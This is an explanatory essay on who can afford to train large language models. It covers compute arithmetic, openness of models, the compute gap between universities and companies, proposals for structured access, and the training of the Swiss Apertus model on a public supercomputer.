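# Who should be able to train large AI models: the arguments over open science and public computing

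## What training a large model takes, and what can be open about it

Large language models are the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training is the process of setting these weights, in which a computer works through an enormous quantity of text and adjusts them a little at a time. The processing power this requires, which specialised chips supply, is called compute.

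Compute is expensive, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes private industry as holding most of it. Several governments now buy or borrow machines so that universities, small firms and public bodies can also train models. Supporters hope this will improve science and make the industry less concentrated. Critics worry about misuse, rival states, and public money turning into private profit.

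Besides compute, training needs data, algorithms and people who know how to combine them. Once someone posts data, algorithms or a finished model online, any number of people can copy them. But a chip running one user's job is unavailable to everyone else, and its owner can turn users away. Sastry and colleagues call this excludability, and it explains why disputes over who may train models so often become disputes over chips.

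### The stages of training

Pre-training comes first and is usually the largest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training program then adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, illustrates the scale. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, pre-trained the 32-billion-parameter version on 5.5 trillion tokens and the 7-billion-parameter version on 5.93 trillion, which *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) converts to 23.7 terabytes of text. Two short stages followed, one heavy in mathematics and code and one that combined long documents with more of the same material.

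A pre-trained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, and post-training turns it into a better one. For Olmo 3, the team first trained the model on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training rewards the successful attempts. Post-training used about 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the amount used in pre-training, but took about nine of the 56 days of training. It consists of many short runs because developers have little theory to predict which settings will work and have to try several. The Olmo team tested four learning rates (how far each adjustment moves the weights) side by side, on 256 chips each, for 36 hours. After the first release, they ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips, which produced a better model.

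Developers across the industry are putting a growing share of their effort into the stages after pre-training. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) conclude that the link between pre-training compute and ability has weakened as developers spend more on model-written training data and on reasoning at the time of use. Pre-training is still the main barrier for most outsiders.

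Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, and anyone who has the weights can do it. It takes few chips and a data set, which can be small. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group at the University of Waterloo built a model that sorts search results by relevance. Each of the group's fine-tuning experiments could run on a single GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual kind of AI chip).

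Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Lin and colleagues compare their model with two older distilled models: RankVicuna, which learned to sort search results from rankings produced by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and RankZephyr, which learned from GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. The developers of RankVicuna and RankZephyr needed permission to query OpenAI's models and a modest amount of compute of their own, but not OpenAI's weights or the chips used to train them. A distilled model can therefore look very cheap, because someone else has already paid to train the stronger model.

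Staff numbers vary as widely as chip counts. The Olmo 3 report has more than 60 authors, including specialists in data cleaning, evaluation and reinforcement learning, while the Waterloo report has four.

### From parameters to GPU-hours

A rule of thumb gives the size of a training run. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, uses it to help them work out which legal duties apply:

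training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a pair of numbers. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The rule suits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token.

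Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰, FLOP. The machine time is this figure divided by the speed of the chip. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, but no real run sustains that speed, because chips wait for data and for one another. Ettinger and colleagues got 41 to 43 per cent of the peak. At 40 per cent, the chip delivers about 396 trillion FLOP per second, and the small model needs about 303,000 seconds, or 84 GPU-hours. (A GPU-hour is one chip used for one hour, the unit in which public programmes award machine time.) A server with eight such chips would finish overnight. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price the Olmo team use in their accounts, the run costs under $200.

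Real runs take more GPU-hours than this, though usually less than twice as many. Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 32 billion tokens for *LinMix*, a study of how to choose the mix of training data. The arithmetic above gives 135 GPU-hours for that run, but they needed 233, on chips of the same generation and with default code they had not specially tuned. For Olmo 3's main pre-training run, the same calculation, at 41 per cent of peak, gives around 720,000 GPU-hours. The actual figure was closer to 980,000, including crashes and restarts.

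| Pre-training run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP by the rule | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 84 (calculated) |
| Baniecki and colleagues | 1 billion | 32 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 233 |
| Lin and colleagues | 3.3 billion | 287 billion | 3.4 × 10²¹ | about 1,600 |
| Ettinger and colleagues | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | about 980,000 |

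The FLOP figure in the Waterloo row counts only about 2 billion parameters, because more than a third of the model's parameters are in look-up tables that take almost no computation to use. The group also used lower-precision arithmetic, which the H100 performs faster, so training ran faster than the 40 per cent assumption would predict.

The formula covers one successful run, but research consists mostly of other runs, which matters to anyone allocating computing time. Baniecki and colleagues trained 30 models at the 1-billion-parameter scale and several thousand smaller ones. With preliminary work and failed jobs, the project took about 51,000 GPU-hours, more than 200 times as many as one of its 1-billion-parameter models. The Olmo team's total of $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 chips, covers applying a recipe they had already worked out on smaller models. The European Commission likewise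 tells companies that they need not count failed experiments, exploratory research, or the compute that trained the teacher model in a distillation. That is sensible enough for a regulator comparing finished models, but a university that applied for compute on the same basis would run out before its research produced results.

GPU-hours also don't measure whether chips are available at the same time. Pre-training Olmo 3 requires many chips to work together in one place for weeks, with fast connections between them. A million GPU-hours scattered over a year, on a few chips at a time in different places, could not be used for it. A programme can therefore have plenty of total capacity and still be unable to host one large run, unless it is willing to make its other users wait.

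### Degrees of openness

People who say that AI should be "open" may mean any of several things.

A model is least open when people can use it only through an interface. The user types into a chat window, or sends requests from a program, and the developer's computers return the output. Anthropic offers its Claude models only this way. The user sees neither the weights nor the training data, and access lasts only as long as the provider and its government allow. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer, after a US government directive against use by foreign nationals. The government later lifted the restriction, but Lin and colleagues cite the episode as a reason for organisations to want their own models.

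With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, or weights, and run or alter them. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, point to Google's Gemma, which a researcher can run on a local computer without sending any information to Google. This is an advantage when working with confidential interviews or medical records. It also makes results easier to repeat, since nobody can replace the model without the researcher knowing. But the weights reveal little about how the developer trained the model. Someone who has only the weights can't rebuild the model with a different mix of data or a different design, and has no sure way of telling whether it worked out a correct answer or had memorised it.

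A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and training recipe. The developers of Olmo 3, a fully open model, also published intermediate versions so that others can study how an ability develops during training. In *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), who built a fully open model in Switzerland, would also include the written principles that guide a model's behaviour. They concede that fully open models are increasingly rare and still less capable than open-weight ones. Lin and colleagues think full openness can legitimately start from widely used public collections of web text, because tracing every sentence back to its author would be absurd.

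Access to the compute needed to train from scratch depends on the person who wants to use a model, not on the model itself. Someone can have that compute without the other kinds of access, or the reverse.

Suppose a doctoral student with one H100 downloads everything the Olmo team released: weights, data, code, and logs. She can run the model, with some compression, and fine-tune at least the smaller version, but repeating the larger one's pre-training on her chip would take about 110 years. The Waterloo group had a milder form of this problem. All the data and code they needed were free to download, but they wanted a second version of their model that reads text in both directions and could not afford another pre-training run. So they converted a late checkpoint of the first model, which took about 340 GPU-hours instead of 1,600. This was a reasonable way to save compute, but it answers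 a slightly different scientific question than a fresh run would have.

Paying for compute does not ensure that the resulting model will be open. A start-up that wins a large award on a public supercomputer could train a model from scratch, control every choice, and charge for access. Unless the award required publication, the start-up would not have to release the weights, the data or a paper. The big AI companies are already in this position with their own machines. Publishing a model also does not give others the means to train the next one.

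Training one model on a thousand chips is hard engineering, because someone has to split the work, keep the chips supplied with data and recover when one fails. Newcomers can now download free software that handles this, which saves months of skilled labour. Good code also keeps the chips busier, which lowers the bill. The Waterloo group used nanochat, a free package by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and changed little except the schedule for increasing the amount of text per step. The Apertus developers adapted Megatron-LM, another free package, for a far larger system.

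This saving is limited, however, because software can at most bring a run up to 100 per cent of a chip's peak speed. At that speed and with no crashes, Olmo 3's main run would still have taken almost 300,000 GPU-hours on the same chips at the same precision. Better algorithms can save more by producing the same ability with fewer operations. But a company with a hundred times the chips can use them too, so they make a given model cheaper for everyone and do little to change who can afford the largest one.

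Who should be able to train a model, and at whose expense, may depend on the scale. At 10²⁰ FLOP, almost anyone with a credit card can already train one. At a few times 10²¹, the Waterloo group used eight chips for about eight days to train a model that came close to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at sorting search results, though it is not a general assistant. At 10²⁴, a team needs about a thousand chips for most of two months and about $2 million. At 10²⁵, the threshold above which EU law presumes that a model may pose systemic risks, pre-training alone would cost nearly $20 million at Olmo 3's prices and efficiency. A professor who wants 2,000 GPU-hours and a consortium that wants ten million are both asking for wider access, but the public would be paying for very different things and taking on very different risks.

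## The scientific argument for giving researchers more compute

The scientific argument for wider access is that universities have fallen far behind companies in compute, that this has weakened independent science and with it the outside scrutiny of powerful models, and that the right remedy is to give researchers enough compute to train models themselves. People who accept the first two claims can still reject the third, because researchers who can't afford to train a large model may learn what they need from one that somebody else has trained.

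### How large the compute gap is

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) collects several recent measures of the gap between companies and universities. Companies produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024, and Epoch AI, the research organisation that keeps the list, found none from academia. In a survey from the same year, the typical academic could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 per cent of respondents had no budget for renting more from a cloud provider.

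The next year was similar. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics, lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87, universities made one, companies and universities together made five, and other organisations made two. Epoch AI picks the models by hand for record results, historical importance or heavy citation, so the list shows who makes the most prominent models. It is a poor guide to how much compute universities have, since a university could double its chips and still not appear on the list.

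The four-GPU figure measures compute directly, but it comes from a small sample. For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions, whom they found through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack. About 60 per cent were doctoral students. Most could use one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and the better-off could use them for weeks. About 41 per cent had no way to run one job across several machines, and one respondent sometimes waited two or three days to use GPUs. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four consumer graphics cards.

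*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found the same number in published work. Hao and colleagues used a language model to extract hardware details from 5,889 papers on foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks) accepted by eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, while the mean was 46 because a few projects used enormous clusters. These figures are rough, as only about one paper in six gave a GPU count. Hao and colleagues also compared 140 papers with what their first authors told them, and found that 46 per cent of these authors had used more GPUs than they had reported in print.

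Hao and colleagues found no significant difference in GPU numbers between papers from universities and papers from companies. Only papers on pre-training used significantly more GPUs. In a 2022 survey of American AI researchers, reported in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), academics and company researchers gave about the same GPU-hours for their most compute-hungry projects, though the academics may have had slower chips. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) compared hardware speed in 2021 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Teams with a company author used hardware five times as powerful as the rest.

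These results are compatible if most published AI research is small-scale, inside companies as well as outside. A company researcher writing an ordinary conference paper has better chips than a professor, but not vastly more. The difference is huge for the largest projects. Even Olmo 3, from a non-profit laboratory, needed 1,024 chips at once, 256 times the typical academic's four.

The gap between researchers and the leading models is also growing quickly. According to Allen and Taufer, the training compute of notable models doubles roughly every five months. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that replacing four A100 chips with four of the newer H100s would cut the training time of a small language model from 18 days to 8. That upgrade would more than double the training speed, but the compute used for leading models grows by about the same factor in six months.

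Public machines have so far added little by comparison. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, estimated the first six computing resources in the US government's pilot scheme for researchers at about 5,000, or 0.03 per cent of the world total. That total overstates what companies have for research, because it includes chips used to serve customers, but hardly by enough to account for the gap.

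Some universities also have much less access to compute than others. According to Allen and Taufer, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71 per cent of the users of shared national machines between 2014 and 2023, and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Additional compute for universities could easily go to the same few dozen departments.

### How the gap changed who does AI research

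Ahmed and Wahed (2020) made an early attempt to measure the damage in *The De-democratization of AI*. They gathered 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were on AI and 47 were on other subjects, such as software engineering. They took 2012 as the turning point, when a neural network trained on GPUs unexpectedly won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest. Deep learning, the use of large neural networks, then spread rapidly through AI but not through most of the other subjects.

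Ahmed and Wahed used the other conferences to predict how many papers each group of institutions would have published at the AI conferences had deep learning not taken off. Their method, generalized synthetic control, finds patterns that the conferences shared before 2012 and projects them forward. The effect is the average, over the AI conferences and the years after the shock, of a simple difference:

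effect = papers actually published − papers predicted without the shock

The study counted papers in two ways. In the main count, a paper by a Google employee and a Stanford professor adds one to the total for companies and one to the total for top universities. In the alternative count, the two authors share the credit for a single paper.

| Group | Change per AI conference per year, main count | Same, with credit shared |
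|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (could be chance) | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (could be chance) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

Universities ranked 201–300 averaged only 20 papers per conference per year across the whole data set, so a loss of 14 is severe. The gains at the top came largely from collaboration. Papers that companies wrote with universities rose by 41 per conference, while papers that companies wrote alone rose by only 8. The companies mostly worked with the top 50 universities. When credit for each paper is split among its authors, the gains at the top roughly halve and every group outside the top 50 loses ground.

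Two checks support the result. Ahmed and Wahed found no such effect at software engineering conferences, and none when they treated 2009 as the year of the shock. They concede that the figure for companies may be too high. If companies moved researchers from other subjects into AI, they would have published less at the comparison conferences, which would have lowered the prediction.

Besiroglu and colleagues counted models instead of papers. From a list of 650 notable models, they selected the quarter that used the most compute relative to other models of their time. Academic laboratories made about 65 per cent of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams with only company researchers made about 81 per cent. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, companies working alone made 16 and a university working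 alone made one.

The shift went less far in China, where government-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence gave researchers money and compute for large models. Switzerland has since let its universities train Apertus on a public supercomputer. The fall in the academic share therefore depends at least partly on what governments fund.

### Compute, salaries or data

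Ahmed and Wahed have good evidence that deep learning changed who publishes, but much weaker evidence that compute was the reason. They note that large companies also have the advantages of private data and the money to hire scarce experts, some on salaries in the millions of dollars. They cite a count of 180 professors whom large companies hired away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018.

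Ahmed and Wahed's statistical test can't separate the effect of compute from other causes. It uses OpenAI's estimate of the compute behind each year's best-known models, so the figure for a given year is the same for Google and a small college. Anything else that grew over those years, such as salaries or companies' data collections, could produce the same correlation. Ahmed and Wahed also compared the words in paper abstracts. Large companies and top universities mentioned GPUs more often, while lower-ranked universities wrote more about support vector machines, an older technique. This evidence is more direct, but a department may stick with an older technique because it couldn't hire anyone who knew the new one.

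Gelles and colleagues surveyed AI researchers drawn from a list of about 31,000 people who had published at leading AI venues or worked in AI companies. They received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Ninety per cent of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52 per cent for large amounts of compute and 51 per cent for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half said they would first hire people, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. Respondents had also abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. According to CSET's summary of the survey, most academics did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for a company.

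There are reasons to discount these answers. Fewer than 2 per cent of the people on the list replied, and the survey took place in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, when large language models were a smaller part of the field. People also adapt to what they have. A professor with four GPUs may never think of a project that needs four hundred, and so would not report abandoning one. Even in 2022, 76 per cent of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project for lack of compute. Academics were more likely than company researchers to say that their needs had outgrown their access, and the heaviest users worried most about running short.

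Hao and colleagues conclude that more compute makes publication at a top conference more likely, but their own comparison gives this little support. At the one conference that publishes its rejected papers, those papers used somewhat fewer GPUs on average than the accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar.

Compute probably explains who trains the largest models, because nobody can pre-train one without it. It explains much less about who publishes AI research in general, where skilled people seem to matter more. The effects of compute and skill are hard to separate, since a large cluster needs engineers to keep it running. Besiroglu and colleagues note that universities seldom employ such staff and that doctoral students often work alone or in small teams. Public funders cannot afford to compete with the biggest companies for both chips and people. *Research Integrity and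 Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the US government's $1.5 billion for non-defence academic AI research with Google's spending on its DeepMind laboratory alone, which was as large. A programme that hands out GPU-hours without engineering help will mostly benefit groups that already have engineers, and CSET warns that it could widen existing inequalities.

### Whether independent science has suffered

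The claim that science and scrutiny have weakened is the hardest of the three to measure. Besiroglu and colleagues measured one part of it, the release of code. In a random sample of 565 NeurIPS papers, 94 presented new models, and 69 of these included code. They estimate that academic-only teams released their code 81 per cent of the time and company-only teams about 49 per cent, a gap of 32 percentage points. With only 94 papers, the size of the gap is uncertain, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce one this large.

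Besiroglu and colleagues make the rest of their case by reasoning. Companies share less, so when they make most of the large models, outsiders have less to examine. Companies also have weak incentives to look for faults, because customers can't easily judge the risks of an AI system and some harms, such as declining trust in what people read online, fall on everybody. A tenured professor can publish bad news about a model without fearing for her job. Their example is a 2021 critique of large language models by Emily Bender and others, which reportedly led to one of its authors losing her job at Google. The episode shows why independence matters, but it is weak support for giving researchers more compute, since Bender and her co-authors did not have to train a large model to write the critique.

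Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 had no published training code and only four had open-source code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training time for several of their largest models. A scientist who doubts a company's account of why such a model performs well can't rerun the training, and often can't find out what it consisted of. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, describes many large-scale findings as difficult or impossible to reproduce because academics lack the data, machines and software behind them.

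Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of the harm done when few groups can run large, careful experiments. In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, a model that connects images with text and performed far better than its predecessors. Researchers credited its contrastive loss, a training objective that rewards the model for matching each picture with its own caption. Two years later, experiments that varied one ingredient at a time showed that the objective mattered less than researchers had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that the field had meanwhile put too much effort into one approach and too little into alternatives. If more groups had been able to run such experiments, they might have found the mistake sooner.

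Academic science has not collapsed, however. Universities still wrote 68 per cent of AI publications in 2024 and companies 11 per cent, excluding papers whose authors' employers Stanford HAI could not identify. The number of company papers among each year's hundred most-cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, though the latest figure may change as citations accumulate. The fall does not mean that companies have become less important, because a company that stopped publishing its best work would also have fewer papers among the most cited.

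Universities seem to do a great deal of AI research, much of it on models that companies made. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most widely used in the papers they studied. Researchers can do excellent work this way, but a company decides which models they can study.

Companies pay for some of the research too. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), they funded 0.6 per cent of papers at leading AI conferences in 1998 and 9 per cent in 2022, after a peak of 11 per cent in 2020. A company could close part of the compute gap by donating chips, and many academics would gladly take them. But those academics would then depend on the company for equipment when they might want to criticise its models, which is a reason for public funding.

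### Which questions need a training run

Even if science has suffered, that doesn't mean researchers should train their own large models. They can study finished models, which are widely available, for a tiny fraction of the cost of training one. Whether that is enough depends on the research question.

| What the researcher needs | Example | What she does | Rough scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interface | Is a chatbot biased against a religious group? | Sends it thousands of prompts and analyses the replies | Under $100 |
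| The weights | Which parts of a model does a task depend on? | Switches parts off and repeats the test | Up to 8 GPUs |
| Intermediate checkpoints | When did a model pick up a false belief? | Puts the same question to versions saved during training | Up to 8 GPUs, for longer |
| A fresh training run | Did one group of documents cause the false belief? | Trains models with and without the documents | 500 to 1,000 GPU-hours for small models |

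Researchers need only an interface to study what a model does. In *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, a 2022 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane estimated the cost of a study of anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3. They assumed 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens and replies of the same length, or 400,000 tokens in total, which would cost $24 at six cents per thousand tokens. Training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $4.6 million, and repeating the training would not have helped answer the question.

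Researchers usually need a model's weights to study how it works inside. After Google released the language model BERT in 2018, researchers began to examine its inner workings, and by 2021 about 3 per cent of all NeurIPS papers studied BERT or its close relatives. In a typical experiment, a researcher disables one component of the trained network and repeats a test, without having to train a model from scratch. If the score falls sharply, the task depended on that component. If the score doesn't change, she can try disabling more.

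Checkpoints, the intermediate versions of a model, help researchers study how it developed. Suppose a fully open model gives the wrong year for a treaty. A student searches the training data and finds forty copies of a web page with the same mistake. She uses the training logs to find when the model was trained on them, then tests the checkpoints from just before and just after on the same question. If the wrong year goes from an unlikely answer to the most likely one, she has good reason to suspect that those pages caused the error. She could do this with Olmo 3, but not with a model that was only open-weight.

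She still wouldn't have proof, because the model was trained on many other documents in the same stretch and one of them might be responsible. To find out, she has to train a model without the forty copies and see whether the error disappears. Two models with a billion parameters, one trained with the pages and one without, would take about 84 GPU-hours each at the size of the worked example in the previous section. Training has random elements, so she should do each run at least three times. Six runs would take about 500 GPU-hours in theory and perhaps 1,000 in practice, or between five and ten days on four H100s.

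But a small model may not pick up the error the way a large one does. If the developers saved everything needed to resume training, she could restart the large model from the last checkpoint before the pages, leave them out, and retrain only the part that followed. Repeating one per cent of Olmo 3's main pre-training run would take almost 10,000 GPU-hours, which is far beyond four GPUs but modest for a public supercomputer.

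Some academics could run more of these experiments than they think. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long it would take to reproduce well-known models on typical university hardware. They timed a few training steps and multiplied, so their figures are projections. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. Four A100 GPUs would need 41 days with default settings, or 18 with freely available software that speeds up training and uses memory better. But the version with 6.9 billion parameters would take the same four GPUs 170 days, and few doctoral students could wait that long.

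A full study also needs many runs. Baniecki and colleagues used 51,000 GPU-hours, which would take nearly a year and a half on four GPUs and cost about $100,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

The scientific argument is strongest at this middle scale, between a thousand and a hundred thousand GPU-hours per project. A typical academic can't do such work, and studying a finished model can't replace it. The results are also useful for larger models, since companies learn from small models before they commit to large ones, as the Olmo team did with its own recipe. The scientific case for giving a university enough compute to rival a frontier model is much weaker. It depends on questions that can't be answered by studying smaller models or existing large ones.

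The number of researchers who need each amount of compute also matters for a programme's design. According to the National Science Foundation workshop's report, few researchers are likely to need hundreds of GPUs for weeks. Many more would be content with four to eight that they could use interactively, mainly for fine-tuning or running existing models. A programme judged by the size of the largest model its users had trained would neglect most of its users.

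### Paying for access to finished models

For questions that need only a finished model, Anderljung and colleagues proposed that public programmes pay for structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights and outsiders study the model through a controlled interface. They wanted the planned US research resource to build a common platform for these interfaces and to let researchers spend their compute budgets on it, even when a company hosted the model. They also wanted the resource to find ways to persuade companies, universities and government agencies to take part.

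Their main argument was cost. They estimated that the GPT-3 bias study cost at most $100. Giving five times that amount, $500, to each of the roughly 19,000 doctoral students in AI in the United States would cost $9.5 million, about as much as training Gopher, a single language model that DeepMind developed in 2021. These prices are old, but relative prices would have to change enormously before training a model cost less than studying a finished one.

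Structured access can also offer more than a chat window. Anderljung and colleagues suggest letting researchers fine-tune models, compare them, and examine their inner workings without downloading them. A university that had trained a risky model could share it with other scientists on the same platform without releasing the weights.

Anderljung and colleagues call access to models the biggest challenge and expect private developers to be the hardest to persuade to take part. They suggest paying them, promising strong security, and appealing to their interest in public trust. A programme can set terms for models trained on its own machines, but the models that most need scrutiny are usually trained elsewhere. Companies also have less reason to volunteer if they have more to hide.

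Safeguards against misuse can also hinder legitimate research. Anderljung and colleagues propose a form of tiered access, in which researchers would apply to use the riskiest models and their use would be monitored for suspicious activity. But a scientist testing whether a model will write propaganda has to ask it for propaganda, and an automatic monitor may mistake her for a propagandist. Besiroglu and colleagues list other unsettled questions, including how to protect a company's intellectual property without ruining the research and how to keep well-connected universities from getting most of the places. They suggest that the US research resource write a standard set of rules.

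Anderljung and colleagues also predicted that companies would increasingly keep their models behind interfaces. They were partly right. In 2025, 45 of the 95 notable models were released through a programming interface, the most common form of release, but the next most common was open weights with no restrictions on use. Scientists can therefore do a great deal of research on capable models they download, without a company's permission or a special platform. They need structured access mainly for the closed models, which include many of the most capable.

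Besiroglu and colleagues also recommend third-party auditing, in which an independent specialist checks a developer's claims about the safety, security or fairness of a system. An auditor can see confidential material that a company would never put on a research platform, and can examine a model that no university could afford to train. But the developer usually has a say in what auditors see and may publish, unless the law gives them stronger rights. An auditor's job is to judge the existing system, so somebody outside the company still has to train alternatives to learn whether different data or a different training method would have made it safer.

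## What public supercomputers have trained so far

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus, the fully open Swiss model, in September 2025. They trained it from scratch on Alps, a public supercomputer that CSCS also runs for climate researchers, weather forecasters and other scientists. Apertus is a good test of whether public compute can train models beyond the middle scale, where the scientific argument is strongest, because its developers published so much detail about what building it required.

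### The size and price of Apertus

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, describe two versions of Apertus, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both learned from 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,800 languages, and about 40 per cent of the data was not in English. The developers estimate that the larger model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule of thumb gives nearly the same answer:

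6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The developers' figure is 7 per cent higher, probably because the rule leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another. By either figure, the run used about six times as much computation as Olmo 3's and was below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

The main run used about 6 million GPU-hours. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that a team with everything set up could train the model in 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. The first figure is lower because it leaves out failures, downtime, loading the weights and early slow spells. At full speed, each chip processed 723 tokens per second. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens take 5.8 million GPU-hours, or 59 days on 4,096 chips, so the 90-day estimate allows about a month for failures and delays. A public programme has to budget for the larger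 number because nobody else can use the chips while they are idle before a restart.

A British government grant of June 2026 implies a price of roughly £3 per GPU-hour. At that price the main run would cost about £18 million, or £27 million with the overheads. Neither figure includes preliminary experiments or salaries, and the technical report credits about 100 people.

Some of the cost came from running the chips below their potential. Training ran at about 32 per cent of the chips' nominal peak speed, calculated by dividing the FLOP by the 6 million GPU-hours. Meta reached 38 to 43 per cent with Llama 3.1, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), about the same as Olmo 3. At 41 per cent, Apertus would have needed about 1.4 million fewer GPU-hours, worth about £4 million. The comparison is a little unfair to the Swiss engineers, because CSCS limits the power each chip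 can draw, so the chips can't reach their nominal peak.

### Turning a scientific supercomputer into an AI service

Alps has 10,752 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, four to a node (one computer in the cluster). That was more than enough for Apertus, but nobody had trained a language model that large on Alps before. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) explains what had to change. The team includes engineers from CSCS, Nvidia and HPE (which built Alps) and researchers from the two universities.

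The first difficulty in training Apertus was storage. The text filled 63 terabytes, in about 2,800 large files, and thousands of chips read from them at once. Other scientists used the same disks, so training slowed whenever their jobs were busy. Converting the text into tokens took only about 60 hours of one node's time, but it put so much load on the disks that other users temporarily had less access to them.

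The engineers moved the training data to solid-state storage, which handles many small reads better, and kept checkpoints on hard disks, which write large files well. Training became much steadier. Some of the trouble returned with the smaller model, because a small model processes text faster and needs more data per second, even on fewer chips.

The network was harder to fix. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, and a delay in one place holds up the rest. As the engineers used more nodes, communication slowed more than it should have. With HPE's help they found that small control messages were getting stuck behind bulk data, and they changed the network software to send the two separately. They also combined many small exchanges into fewer large ones. In the end, each chip in a group of 4,096 did about 80 per cent as much work as a chip in a group of 32.

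Other faults came from standard software. A bug in the Linux operating system kept crashing nodes. A fix had existed since 2022, but the newest version CSCS had approved for Alps did not include it, so the engineers built a workaround into Nvidia's driver. Linux also stored copies of files in the GPUs' memory, which left too little room for the model. A faulty Nvidia library made large jobs almost certain to crash at the start, although the same code usually worked in small tests.

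One bug from the later reinforcement learning work shows why problems like this appear only at scale. Programs on the same node picked network ports at random, and in small tests two of them picked the same port about 0.6 per cent of the time. If each node has that chance of a clash, the chance of at least one clash among 256 nodes is 1 − 0.994²⁵⁶, close to the 78 per cent that Coles and colleagues report. A university group that had tested its code on a few nodes would have had no reason to expect this.

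Even after these repairs, something failed every few hours, so the team saved a checkpoint every 250 training steps. At full scale and full speed, 250 steps took about 24 minutes. The team therefore lost at most that much work in a crash, plus the time to restart. Saving more often would have reduced the loss from each crash but slowed the run between crashes. Each job also automatically queued the next one, and CSCS kept spare nodes ready to replace broken ones.

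CSCS also changed how it runs Alps. Supercomputing centres traditionally maintain one set of software for everybody, but AI researchers want to bring their own, replace it often, and sometimes change even the drivers. CSCS lets them package their software in containers, which hold a program together with everything it needs to run. It also uses software to divide Alps into separate clusters, so engineers can change the AI cluster without disrupting the weather forecasters' work. They can move nodes between clusters by changing a label, and did so to give Apertus more chips before its release deadline.

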